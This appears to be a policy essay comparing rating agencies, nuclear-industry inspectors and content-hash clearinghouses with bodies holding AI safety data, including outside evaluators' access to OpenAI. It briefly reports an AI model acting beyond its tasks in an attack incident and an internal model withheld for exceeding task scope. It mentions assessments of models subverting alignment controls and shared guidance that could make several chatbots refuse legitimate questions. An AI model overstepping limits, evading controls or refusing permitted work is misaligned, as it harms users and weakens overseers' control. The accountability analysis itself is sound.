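European supervisors have similar powers and limits. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) has directly supervised rating agencies registered in the EU since 2011, and in 2021 it fined Moody's €3.7 million over conflicts of interest involving the company's shareholders. But EU law bars ESMA from interfering with the content of ratings.

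The largest penalties came from prosecutors. In 2015, S&P agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims by the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia over its mortgage ratings. In 2017, Moody's agreed to pay almost $864 million, or about three and a half months of its ratings revenue at the 2023 level. Both settlements came at least eight years after the worst ratings. S&P had claimed the government sued it in revenge for its 2011 downgrade of American debt, but retracted the claim as part of its settlement.

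Dodd-Frank also required federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules, but this was slow. The SEC removed them from a rule against manipulating the price of new securities 13 years after the act (Fishman, 2023, *SEC amendments remove credit ratings from Regulation M*). Some private contracts also still rely on ratings. An article in Open Banker criticizes many funds' investment guidelines for requiring a rating from S&P or Moody's, regardless of how other agencies rate the bond.

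The market has opened up only slightly. At the end of 2023 the big three had issued 94.15% of outstanding ratings, compared with 98.8% in 2007, and they earned 91.9% of the industry's revenue. Without government bonds, their share of ratings was about 79%. In asset-backed securities it was 67%, so smaller agencies have made real progress there.

Strict supervision can keep rivals out. In 2013, Egan-Jones, a small agency that claims to have warned investors early about Enron and Lehman Brothers, lost its right to issue officially recognized ratings of government debt and asset-backed securities. *SEC Rejects Egan-Jones' Bid To Rate Gov't Securities, ABS* (Corso, 2026) reports that on 12 August 2026 the SEC refused the agency's application to regain that right because the application contained inaccurate information. Egan-Jones (2026) replied that it expected to resolve the SEC's concerns and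 that its other registrations were unaffected.

In March the SEC had also denied the firm an exemption from a rule against rating any client that supplies 10% or more of an agency's revenue, as Bloomberg Law's *Egan-Jones Criticizes SEC Over Client Concentration Limits* (2026) reported. The rule is a sensible answer to the issuer-pays conflict, but it is easiest for large agencies to follow. An agency needs at least eleven paying clients to comply, and there are not many more frontier developers than that in the world.

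### How far the comparison with AI safety data goes

The agencies' history shows how quickly a private finding can become powerful once the law attaches consequences to it. Few laws yet do this for the findings of AI model evaluators, so a body like METR has less power today than that history would suggest. The history is a better guide to what could happen with the licensed verifiers in SB 813 or the FRONTIER Act, especially as developers would often pay them. The agencies' mistakes are also easier to detect than those of custodians of AI safety data, because the agencies publish most of their conclusions and the custodians do not.

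| | Public credit rating | Private credit rating | Confidential finding about an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the conclusion? | Anyone | The issuer and selected investors | The developer, and others if a contract or law allows it |
| Who sees the evidence? | The agency and the issuer | The agency and the issuer | The evaluator and the developer |
| What can outsiders compare it with? | Defaults, market prices and other ratings | Very little | Very little, unless there is a public incident |
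| Do rules depend on it? | Yes, though fewer since 2010 | Yes, in insurance | Rarely so far |

Nearly all the evidence against the agencies depended on their ratings being public. The Commission could count downgrades because Moody's had announced them, and Jiang, Stanford and Xie could compare two agencies' grades for the same bond. The agencies also issue thousands of ratings, and some borrowers default every year, so leniency eventually shows up in default statistics. Frontier AI releases are so few that, even if every evaluator published its verdicts, outsiders would need many years to learn which evaluators were too lenient.

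Private ratings are a closer match. An agency gives these only to the issuer or to selected investors, and the Structured Finance Association's *Private Ratings in Focus as Private Credit Market Grows* (2025) notes that contracts restrict their wider disclosure. American insurers use them to calculate how much capital they must hold, so ratings that policyholders cannot see help determine how safe their insurers are. Small and medium-sized agencies issue over 80% of the private ratings on insurers' investments. Analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, compared private ratings with their own assessments of the same securities and found that the private ratings were generally higher.

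The NAIC worried that it was relying on these ratings blindly. It accepted ratings from any agency registered with the SEC, but the SEC, according to its staff report, leaves users to judge whether a rating is sound, so neither regulator was checking. In August 2024 the NAIC adopted a procedure that lets its analysts challenge a rating that does not seem a reasonable assessment of the risk and replace it with their own when setting capital requirements. The rating can stay confidential, but it no longer binds the regulator. A law that relied on confidential findings about AI models could give the supervising agency the same right, provided the agency had staff who could assess the evidence independently.

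## How have private bodies that hold safety and security data been held to account?

Three other private bodies keep nearly all their data from the public, so they resemble a custodian of AI safety data more closely than the rating agencies do. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects American nuclear plants and grades them in confidence. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) runs a database that helps online platforms recognize terrorist material. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) receives platforms' reports of child sexual abuse images and passes them to the police.

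### Why utilities care about a secret grade

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated and concluded that obeying the rules was not enough. It told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, explains that INPO has no legal authority over the companies. Only the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, can write binding rules or fine a utility.

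At the time of that review, INPO's inspectors visited each plant about every 17 months. The teams include staff from other utilities. They watch operators and maintenance crews at work and compare what they see with INPO's standards, which are stricter than the law. They report to the utility's chief executive in person, and INPO grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

Joseph Rees explains in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) why companies found it hard to ignore INPO's grades, even though nobody outside the industry saw them. Once a year INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how every plant had done, so the head of a badly run company had to face his peers. The other executives had reason to care, because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Most of their companies also had local monopolies, so they lost no customers by helping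 another utility.

Bad grades can also affect a company's insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the utilities set up and own, receives INPO's evaluations. It covers property damage and part of the cost of replacement electricity when a plant is out of service, so the utilities would share the cost of an accident at another company's plant.

### Peach Bottom

Rees's book tells how INPO helped unseat the management of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant was getting worse and told the chief executive. A year later they gave it a 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the chief executive several times in 1986 and met him privately, and that autumn the grade improved to 4. The NRC had also fined the company three times in 1983 and 1984 for violations caused by staff errors.

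On 31 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down a nuclear plant because operators had been sleeping on shift. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely. Its information came from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make the operators more professional. They went to the NRC after managers did not act on their complaints.

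The company blamed the operators, while INPO blamed headquarters. In December 1987 Pate asked to see the interviews from the company's internal investigation. The chief operating officer resisted, then agreed after a long telephone call. The files were seven inches thick. Witnesses described rubber-band fights, video games, and one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

On 11 January 1988 Pate wrote to the chairman of a committee of the company's board. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and noted that nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held accountable for it. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded it to the NRC with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned on 3 February, according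 to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert.

NRC's *Philadelphia Electric Company (PECO) Nuclear Management Update* (1988) reported that in March the company hired a new president and a new nuclear chief from outside and announced that its chairman, James Everett, would retire in April. But Everett stayed on the board as chairman of its executive committee, according to Philadelphia Electric Company (1988), and did not leave the board until October, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

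INPO had escalated its warnings much as Charnock and colleagues recommend that AI evaluators do. It had warned managers for more than two years before the shutdown, with little effect. When its letter reached the board, the reactors were idle and the company needed the NRC's permission to restart them. INPO's judgment probably determined who lost their jobs, but the NRC's order had created the crisis.

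### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

American nuclear plants improved after INPO began its work. In 2010, James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, told the commission investigating the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had gone from seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s to usually none. The typical capacity factor, a plant's output as a share of what it could produce at full power all year, rose from 63% to more than 91%.

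It's hard to say how much of this improvement INPO caused, because every American nuclear utility belongs to it and there are no non-members to compare them with. Over the same period, the NRC tightened its rules, companies bought simulators to train their operators, and some of the worst plants closed. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram (2012) found that deregulation and mergers were associated with a 10% increase in the operating performance of nuclear plants, mainly because plants spent less time shut down, but deregulation came too late to explain the improvement of the 1980s.

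Counts of shutdowns are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the pressurized cooling water. The corrosion had gone on for years, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it.

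The NRC's staff had drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of 2001 because similar reactors had cracks, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The company, FirstEnergy, had given the NRC false information about the lid's condition, and in 2006 it agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Secrecy towards the public therefore doesn't fully explain the failure, since a public regulator with legal powers also missed the hole.

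This kind of inspection had already failed to prevent a breakdown at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant. According to GAO, an NRC team reviewed the plant's management controls in the summer of 1984, but equipment failures and operator errors later disabled the system that supplied water to cool the reactor. The NRC then replaced such reviews with detailed inspections of hardware. INPO's evaluations were similar to the reviews the NRC had abandoned, though more thorough. An AI verifier that audits a developer's procedures without testing its models could miss problems in the same way.

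### Keeping INPO's reports from the public

INPO lets the NRC read its reports on condition that the agency does not publish them without INPO's consent. In the 1980s the Critical Mass Energy Project, part of the consumer group Public Citizen, requested some of these reports under the Freedom of Information Act. They described events at nuclear plants and drew on candid comments from employees. The act exempts confidential commercial information, but under the test then in use, an agency usually had to show that disclosure would cause harm, such as making it harder to get such information in future.

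The federal appeals court in Washington changed the test in August 1992. ELR's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* summarizes the ruling as extending the exemption to any commercial or financial information that someone gives the government voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. INPO's reports met both conditions. Critical Mass objected that agencies and companies could now agree to call a submission voluntary to hide it. The majority replied that the act does not require agencies to use their powers in the way that makes the most information public. Four judges dissented, including Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a Supreme Court justice.

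In 2016 Congress barred agencies from withholding a record under most exemptions, including this one, unless they reasonably foresee that release would harm an interest the exemption protects. But in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court dropped the requirement to prove substantial competitive harm, even for information that companies have to submit. The exemption now covers information that its owner customarily and actually keeps private, at least where the government has promised to keep it private. An AI developer's confidential safety reports could therefore be hard to obtain from an agency, whether or not the developer had to submit them.

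Pate's letter about Peach Bottom is public, apparently because someone requested it from the NRC in 1989. After 1992, the agency would have had a much better case for refusing the request.

INPO's secrecy also affected what the NRC published. GAO found that the NRC issued about 90 public notices a year to warn plants of possible safety problems. In about a dozen cases over two years, it decided not to issue one because INPO had already warned the industry privately. One case concerned pressure-relief valves that three plants had set incorrectly. The utilities knew of the danger, but residents near other plants with the same valves may not have. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless of what INPO had done.

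An earlier NRC decision fits the relocation argument better. In 1981 the NRC sent special teams to examine management at ten plants. The next year it began cutting these examinations to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work. For a time, private inspections replaced some public ones, though GAO found no evidence that the NRC was still relying on INPO in this way by 1991.

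### GIFCT's shared database

Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017, after European governments threatened legislation over terrorist propaganda. It is an industry pool, like the Frontier Model Forum for AI developers. When a member finds a video it considers terrorist material, software converts the file into a *hash*, a string of numbers that identifies it. The member labels the hash and adds it to a shared database. Other members can then check their users' uploads against the database without exchanging the video.

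At the end of 2024 the database contained about 2.3 million hashes of 408,000 distinct items, mostly images (GIFCT, 2025). Only members with an information-sharing agreement can use it. A match doesn't automatically lead to removal, because each company applies its own rules.

In practice the choice may be less independent than that. If a large platform mistakes a journalist's footage of a massacre for propaganda and lists it in the database, every platform that blocks matches without review will repeat the mistake. Without the database, the journalist could post the footage elsewhere. Small companies are the most likely to skip review, because a shortage of staff is part of why they join. One early member, the text- and image-sharing site JustPaste.it, had a single operator, who struggled to judge posts in Arabic.

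*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) calls this kind of cooperation a *content cartel*, meaning an arrangement in which platforms work together to remove material or people without adequate oversight. Douek sees a case for some cooperation, because terrorists move from site to site and shared tools spare small companies from cruder measures, such as removing all Arabic text. She objects that nobody outside GIFCT could find out what was in the database or who had put it there, and that no independent body could audit it or hear a challenge.

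Douek also worries that cooperation makes decisions look more legitimate than they are. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on mosques in Christchurch in 2019, GIFCT's members announced that they had added over 800 hashes. Outsiders could not tell whether these covered most copies of the video, or whether some came from legitimate news reports. She also cites the Global Network Initiative, which assessed whether technology companies respected human rights. Its reviews did not reveal how much data several members were sharing with the US government. The public learned this from Edward Snowden's leaks.

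Her best example of an error that spread comes from a different list, kept by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that identifies child abuse images for internet providers to block. In 2008 the charity added the cover of a rock album. Providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most people in Britain temporarily could not edit Wikipedia at all. The charity was able to reverse its decision within days because Wikipedia is prominent and its editors noticed. But a Syrian activist whose video disappears from several sites at once may never learn that the sites used the same hash.

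### What GIFCT changed

GIFCT commissioned a human rights assessment from the consultancy BSR, which published it in 2021 with dozens of recommendations. One concern was bias in GIFCT's database, which had at first covered only groups on a United Nations sanctions list of al-Qaida and Islamic State affiliates and so largely omitted far-right violence. GIFCT has since added attackers' manifestos and labels for types of behaviour. BSR then worked with GIFCT on reviews of prospective members and on training, which makes it a less independent judge of GIFCT's progress since the assessment.

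GIFCT members can now record whether they agree with another member's hash, but by the end of 2024 only about 2% of hashes had any such feedback, nearly all of it favourable. About three-quarters of the behavioural labels were for glorifying terrorism, a category whose definition Douek had called unclear. An outside auditor might also be unable to check some hashes, because GIFCT never holds the original files and members delete theirs when their retention periods end.

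Researchers from START, an American terrorism research centre, led a review of GIFCT's hash-sharing database in 2024. In its *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, GIFCT promised to carry out their recommendations on transparency and accuracy during 2025. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) reports that Discord and Twitch won elections for seats on its board for 2026. Previously, the board's only members were Meta, Microsoft and YouTube. An independent committee of academics, officials and civil society groups advises the board but cannot overrule it. These changes do much more to make GIFCT accountable to its member companies than to the people whose posts those companies remove.

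GIFCT is meanwhile growing. Seven companies joined in 2025, including Anthropic, and it activated its emergency procedure for attacks 14 times, twice as often as in 2024. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Convergence and the Limits of Technical Solutions to Counter Online Hate* credits that procedure with helping to limit the spread of attackers' livestreams and manifestos. That is a real benefit, and an emergency leaves little time to consult outsiders, but the lack of time is a weaker excuse for not checking the hashes afterwards.

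### When a private clearinghouse counts as the government

NCMEC is also a private nonprofit, but Congress has given it a legal role that GIFCT lacks. Federal law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC's CyberTipline once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it. NCMEC must make the reports available to law enforcement.

In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court had to decide whether the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) was part of the government. AOL's filter had matched one of four images attached to an email from Walter Ackerman, and AOL forwarded the whole email to NCMEC without opening it. An NCMEC analyst opened it, looked at all four images and alerted the police. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government but not by private people, so Ackerman's challenge depended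 on NCMEC's status.

Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, wrote that NCMEC was a governmental entity because Congress had named it in statutes, given it law enforcement duties that no other private body had, and allowed it to knowingly receive and keep images that would be illegal for anyone else to possess. He wrote that even if NCMEC were private, it had acted as the government's agent. He also concluded that opening the email was a search because the analyst had seen more than AOL's filter had revealed.

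Ackerman won the argument but did not go free. The courts later allowed the evidence because the investigators had relied in good faith on the law as they understood it.

The ruling changed how NCMEC and the police work. According to a 2024 Stanford Internet Observatory report, NCMEC generally does not open a reported file unless the company says an employee has viewed it. Police may then need a warrant to open the file themselves, which delays them. Courts disagree about whether a hash match alone lets an officer open the file without a warrant. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have said that it can, while the Second and Ninth have required a warrant.

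These duties protect people whose messages NCMEC might search, but they give the public no right to its records and do little for a victim whose case it overlooks. *Ackerman* also raises the question of whether the body is private at all, which the private nondelegation cases do not. The same question would arise if a law required developers to send their safety records to a single named nonprofit.

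NCMEC has gone further than GIFCT in letting an outsider check its data. It hired the contractor Concentrix to review the more than 500,000 images and videos behind its hash list, and reported in 2024 that 99.99% met the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. That definition is much clearer than any definition of terrorist propaganda, so GIFCT could not expect a similar score. But the audit shows that a custodian can have a secret database checked without publishing it.

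### Comparing the three

| Question | INPO | GIFCT | NCMEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom does it answer? | Member utilities | A board of member companies | Its own board, Congress as a funder, and the courts in criminal cases |
| What must it show them? | Members and NEIL receive evaluations; the NRC can read them; the public cannot | Members see the hashes and any feedback; the public gets annual totals | Police receive reports; the public gets statistics |
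| Who can overrule it? | Nobody can change a grade, but the NRC makes its own decisions about a plant | Each platform can ignore a hash | Judges can exclude evidence; police can decline to act |
| What can it lose? | The cooperation of utilities and the trust of the NRC | Members and their money | Federal funding, its legal role, and cases in court |
| Can affected outsiders challenge it? | No, though residents can petition the NRC about a plant | Not directly; a user can appeal to the platform that removed a post | A defendant can challenge a search; others have little recourse |

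### Did secrecy produce candour?

INPO told GAO that publication would make utilities defensive, so that they would talk less openly to inspectors and aim to satisfy the rules instead of exceeding them. This prediction is reasonable, since employees probably do speak more freely to a visiting engineer than to a reporter.

The evidence for it is thin, however. INPO was sometimes quicker than the regulator. In September 1989 it circulated a report on a loss of power three months earlier at the Brunswick plant in North Carolina, and the NRC's staff did not identify a need for their own warning until December. But plants have to report such events to the NRC, and those reports are public, so INPO could learn the basic facts without relying on anyone's candour.

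NRC staff told GAO that INPO's findings were very general and that their own inspectors already knew of any significant problems. If so, confidentiality helped INPO uncover little that the NRC didn't already know. But when Public Citizen compared 56 INPO reports and evaluations with the NRC's assessments of the same plants, it concluded that the NRC had failed to address issues INPO had raised in all eight areas the group examined, according to Energy Daily's *Public citizen slams NRC on nuclear inspections*. Neither source is neutral, since the NRC's staff were defending their own inspections and Public Citizen campaigned against nuclear power.

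Peach Bottom is the clearest test of whether confidentiality makes managers candid, and it didn't there. Pate wrote that conditions had been worse than managers had told INPO, even though they could expect INPO to keep what they said from the public. They still feared losing their jobs and their permission to restart the plant. An AI developer may likewise hide bad news from an evaluator that promises confidentiality if the evaluator can influence whether a model is released.

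### Does the regulator explain the difference?

INPO has the best record of the three at supervising its own members. Rees attributes much of its authority to the NRC, and the order of events at Peach Bottom supports him. Executives who ignored INPO risked attracting a regulator that could close their plant.

Private safety programmes can fail even when a government also regulates their members. After a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, American chemical companies adopted a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care. The government regulated these companies too, but the industry's association did not inspect them or punish those that broke the code. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members reduced their pollution more slowly than comparable companies outside the programme. INPO, by contrast, inspected every plant and told the chief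 executives of other companies how it had done.

Accountability also depends on which mistakes the authorities punish. The NRC could penalize a utility for running an unsafe plant, so INPO's members wanted to hear about problems early. Governments pressed GIFCT's members over terrorist videos that stayed online but rarely over legitimate videos that were taken down, so the companies had more reason to build a large database than to check it for errors. NCMEC faces defendants who will contest an improper search, and it has become careful about which files it opens. An agency that penalized an AI custodian only for missing dangerous models would probably lead it to raise too many false alarms.

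## Who controls the AI safety data that private bodies hold today?

INPO drew much of its authority from a regulator that could close its members' plants. The Frontier Model Forum has no such regulator, and no agency has a right to read what the Forum's members tell one another. The outside evaluators are in a weaker position than either body because they need access to the developers' internal information, and the developers decide how much to give them.

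### A club run by its members

Four of the six member companies set up the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The founders announced that they would arrange its charter, governance and funding themselves, and that an executive board would lead the work. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that it was "industry-supported" and had put more than $10 million into AI security research and evaluations. He also said it was a 501(c)(6), a tax status American law reserves for business leagues and similar bodies that promote their members' common interests. METR and Transluce, by contrast, are 501(c)(3) charities and must serve a public purpose.

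A trade body can properly serve its industry, and the Forum has a policy against lobbying. But a Forum employee who wanted to warn the public about a member's model would have to defy the companies that fund the Forum.

The March 2025 agreement took about a year to prepare because the companies' lawyers had to work out what competitors could safely tell one another. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* gives examples of the three subjects on which companies may share information. Weaknesses include jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and poisoned training data. Threats include the identity and methods of people trying to break into a model or manipulate it. Capabilities of concern include skill at hacking, developing biological weapons and acting autonomously. Neither a company's failure to follow its own safety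 procedures nor a decision to release a model despite a bad test clearly fits any of these subjects.

Sharing is voluntary, so a member that discovers a dangerous capability may tell nobody. The Forum describes the agreement on its website but does not seem to have published the text. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Forum staff read what members send, how long a company may wait before sharing, or what happens to a member that uses a rival's disclosure commercially.

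Outsiders learn little about the results of the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing. Its *Progress Update*, from February 2026, lists collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols among what members had exchanged, but gives no count of disclosures and no example of a danger averted. GIFCT, which is not very open either, does publish the number of hashes in its database.

According to the same update, the Forum has also used information shared through the channel to write guidance on dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. Common guidance probably makes it harder for an attacker to get an answer by trying one model after another. It could also lead several companies to refuse the same legitimate question, and a virologist refused by three chatbots would have no way of knowing that their developers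 had worked from one document. Douek's objection to GIFCT would then apply to the Forum too, though the Forum said it hoped to share more about this guidance later in 2026.

Non-members receive nothing under the agreement. SpaceXAI, for instance, trains frontier models but was not among the six members Meserole listed in June. The Forum said in February that it intended to try voluntary sharing with outside companies, starting with other frontier developers.

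Governments mostly get their information by other routes. Meserole pointed Congress to the voluntary channels that individual developers already have with CAISI, and urged it to strengthen existing channels instead of creating new ones. He also wanted the government to clarify when it might have to publish what companies tell it. Companies already have fairly strong protection against such publication because of the court rulings on INPO's reports and on commercial secrets.

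The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes a mandate to connect industry, civil society and government. More than three years after the Forum's founding, civil society is still not included in the private channel.

Safety and commercial interest are hardest to separate when the members discuss the copying of their models. In adversarial distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, on an industrial scale and against the provider's terms. Meserole told Congress that the copy acquires the original's capabilities without its safeguards, so anyone who obtains it can misuse it. This is a security problem, but stopping the copying also protects the developer from a cheaper rival.

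Data on suspected copying seems to fit the agreement's category of threats. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. If several members identified the same customer as responsible for copying and all cut it off, the effect would be close to a boycott. A customer wrongly identified would have nobody at the Forum to appeal to, and might not know that the companies had shared information about it. An antitrust agency could investigate, but only if someone reported the matter.

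### How far outsiders got inside OpenAI

Evaluators gained more access to OpenAI over 2026, though they started with little. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked remotely through the interface that software developers use. OpenAI supplied a "railfree" version of the model, apparently one without its usual safeguards, and let METR read the raw chains of thought. In exchange, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement. It also gave OpenAI approval over its post.

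In the summer pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who had an escort on site and could read internal code and documents and question some of the technical staff. A public summary of the findings came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended.

The Straits Times reports that, unlike in some previous evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions. Readers of the summary therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI removed a few file names or the most worrying finding. If redactions are disclosed, readers at least know that something is missing. METR and Redwood agreed to these terms in advance and said they expected later evaluations to be more transparent.

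The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack was a harder test of outside access, because OpenAI had an embarrassing failure to explain. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. Critics complained that the team could examine only activity from 7 to 13 July and answer only seven agreed questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

OpenAI said that its own researchers also had no access to the model that had done most of the damage, so an outsider with an ordinary employee's access could not have reached it either. According to Mother Jones, the team relied on AI agents because it had so much material to review. Most of these agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the incident.

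Even so, the inquiry produced an account of the attack that OpenAI had not written alone. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the details shook the field, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI had invited the investigators and set their limits, but their findings probably still added to the pressure on it to give more outsiders access.

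### The terms of the November agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for its four assessors on matters such as scope, on-site security, disputes and conflicts of interest, but the individual terms differ a good deal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the assessors' side of the agreement, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI on what each group will do.

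| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment (their tendency to do what developers intend) or the controls on them | Six people for four months; OpenAI pre-approves the employees they talk to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for success | One run only; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
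| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

The choice of questions matters as much as the access. Apollo will test four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that demanding tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Because Apollo named these claims before starting, dropping an awkward one later will be harder. METR can set its own priorities, but only within the single training run. It had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive".

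Each Transluce employee also needs OpenAI's approval to join the pilot, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable, since a company has good reason not to give its training records to someone about to join a competitor. But OpenAI could also reject a capable critic and give security as the reason. Transluce says it will publish its requests for access and OpenAI's answers, but it makes no such promise about rejected staff.

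Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for cuts to protect intellectual property and other non-public information, a category that covers nearly everything an embedded assessor is likely to see. Apollo's terms are usefully narrower. In the passages Zvi quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request cuts simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both groups can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions, which is a clear improvement on the summer pilot.

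Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that colleagues had switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo could report this only if OpenAI confirmed it or Apollo found the gap in the logs. Otherwise it could say only that OpenAI had declined to attest to something, and explain how this limited its conclusions.

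There is a fair case for this rule, since an engineer may misremember or know only part of the story, and an assessor who published gossip would deserve little trust. But the rule lets the company under examination choose which of its employees' statements to confirm. Apollo's right to announce a refusal therefore matters a great deal, because a series of refusals on the same subject would suggest that something was wrong, even if a single one might mean little.

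Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, a restriction that would matter most in an emergency. Most unreleased models become public within months, and outsiders can then test them. But a developer may keep a model in-house because it is dangerous. ITPro reported that OpenAI had already decided against releasing its next Astra model because the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. If Transluce found something alarming in such a model while OpenAI's staff were still using it, the public report could not include the result.

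The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access and redactions to that committee, either directly or after trying OpenAI's executives. Transluce says the committee is independent of management, but it is still part of OpenAI's own structure. Under the terms Transluce describes, no court, agency or outside arbitrator decides whether a redaction is justified, and no public official automatically receives the unredacted report.

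### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

OpenAI's four outside assessors have so far not had the access that employees have, and Transluce, one of the four, calls its own access "not comparable." Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on Apollo's approved list. Zvi adds that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

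OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. These answers explain why OpenAI would start cautiously, but Altman had not mentioned a cautious start in his pledge. OpenAI now presents the assessments as supporting its commitments under the White House accord, which called for much less.

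"Employee-like" access was a loose standard, since most employees of a large company can't open most of its files. METR suggested a better one in October, saying that evaluators should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would typically have. By that measure, access to Slack may matter less than access to training code for some projects, but it would matter a lot for finding out whether staff had ignored a warning.

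Mother Jones objects that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what the investigators see. Mother Jones's parent organization is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the objection doesn't depend on the outlet being neutral. The assessors knowingly accepted these limits. Transluce did so because it will see material that outside evaluators have generally not had, and because it and OpenAI intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo considered its right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal.

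Those are good reasons to accept a pilot, and a refusal would have left the public with only OpenAI's own account. But the planned follow-up creates a problem, because Transluce's six weeks end in mid-January and it will probably be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of its second visit. Transluce may not let the negotiation influence the report, but readers will have to take that partly on trust.

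### Anthropic hires an assessor

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did and chose a different kind of assessor. According to CNBC (2026), staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test Anthropic's safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Anthropic is paying for this directly. It said the work was urgent and no settled system existed for funding independent evaluation, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

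This arrangement, in which the party being assessed pays the assessor, went wrong at the credit rating agencies. Accenture has some protection because it is so large that losing the fee would hardly affect it. But it also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help other companies adopt Claude, and a damning report could harm that business.

Anthropic was also discussing partial embedded evaluations with METR and other nonprofits, which would pay for the work themselves. METR has published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its model development. NPR reports that the assessment prompted calls for new regulation and concern about how close companies are to having AI build more powerful AI. No developer would want that reaction, so METR evidently can still publish findings that are unwelcome to a company it wants to work with.

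### Three dismissals

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A spokesperson told CNBC that the three had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Korbak and Balesni said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding external assessors.

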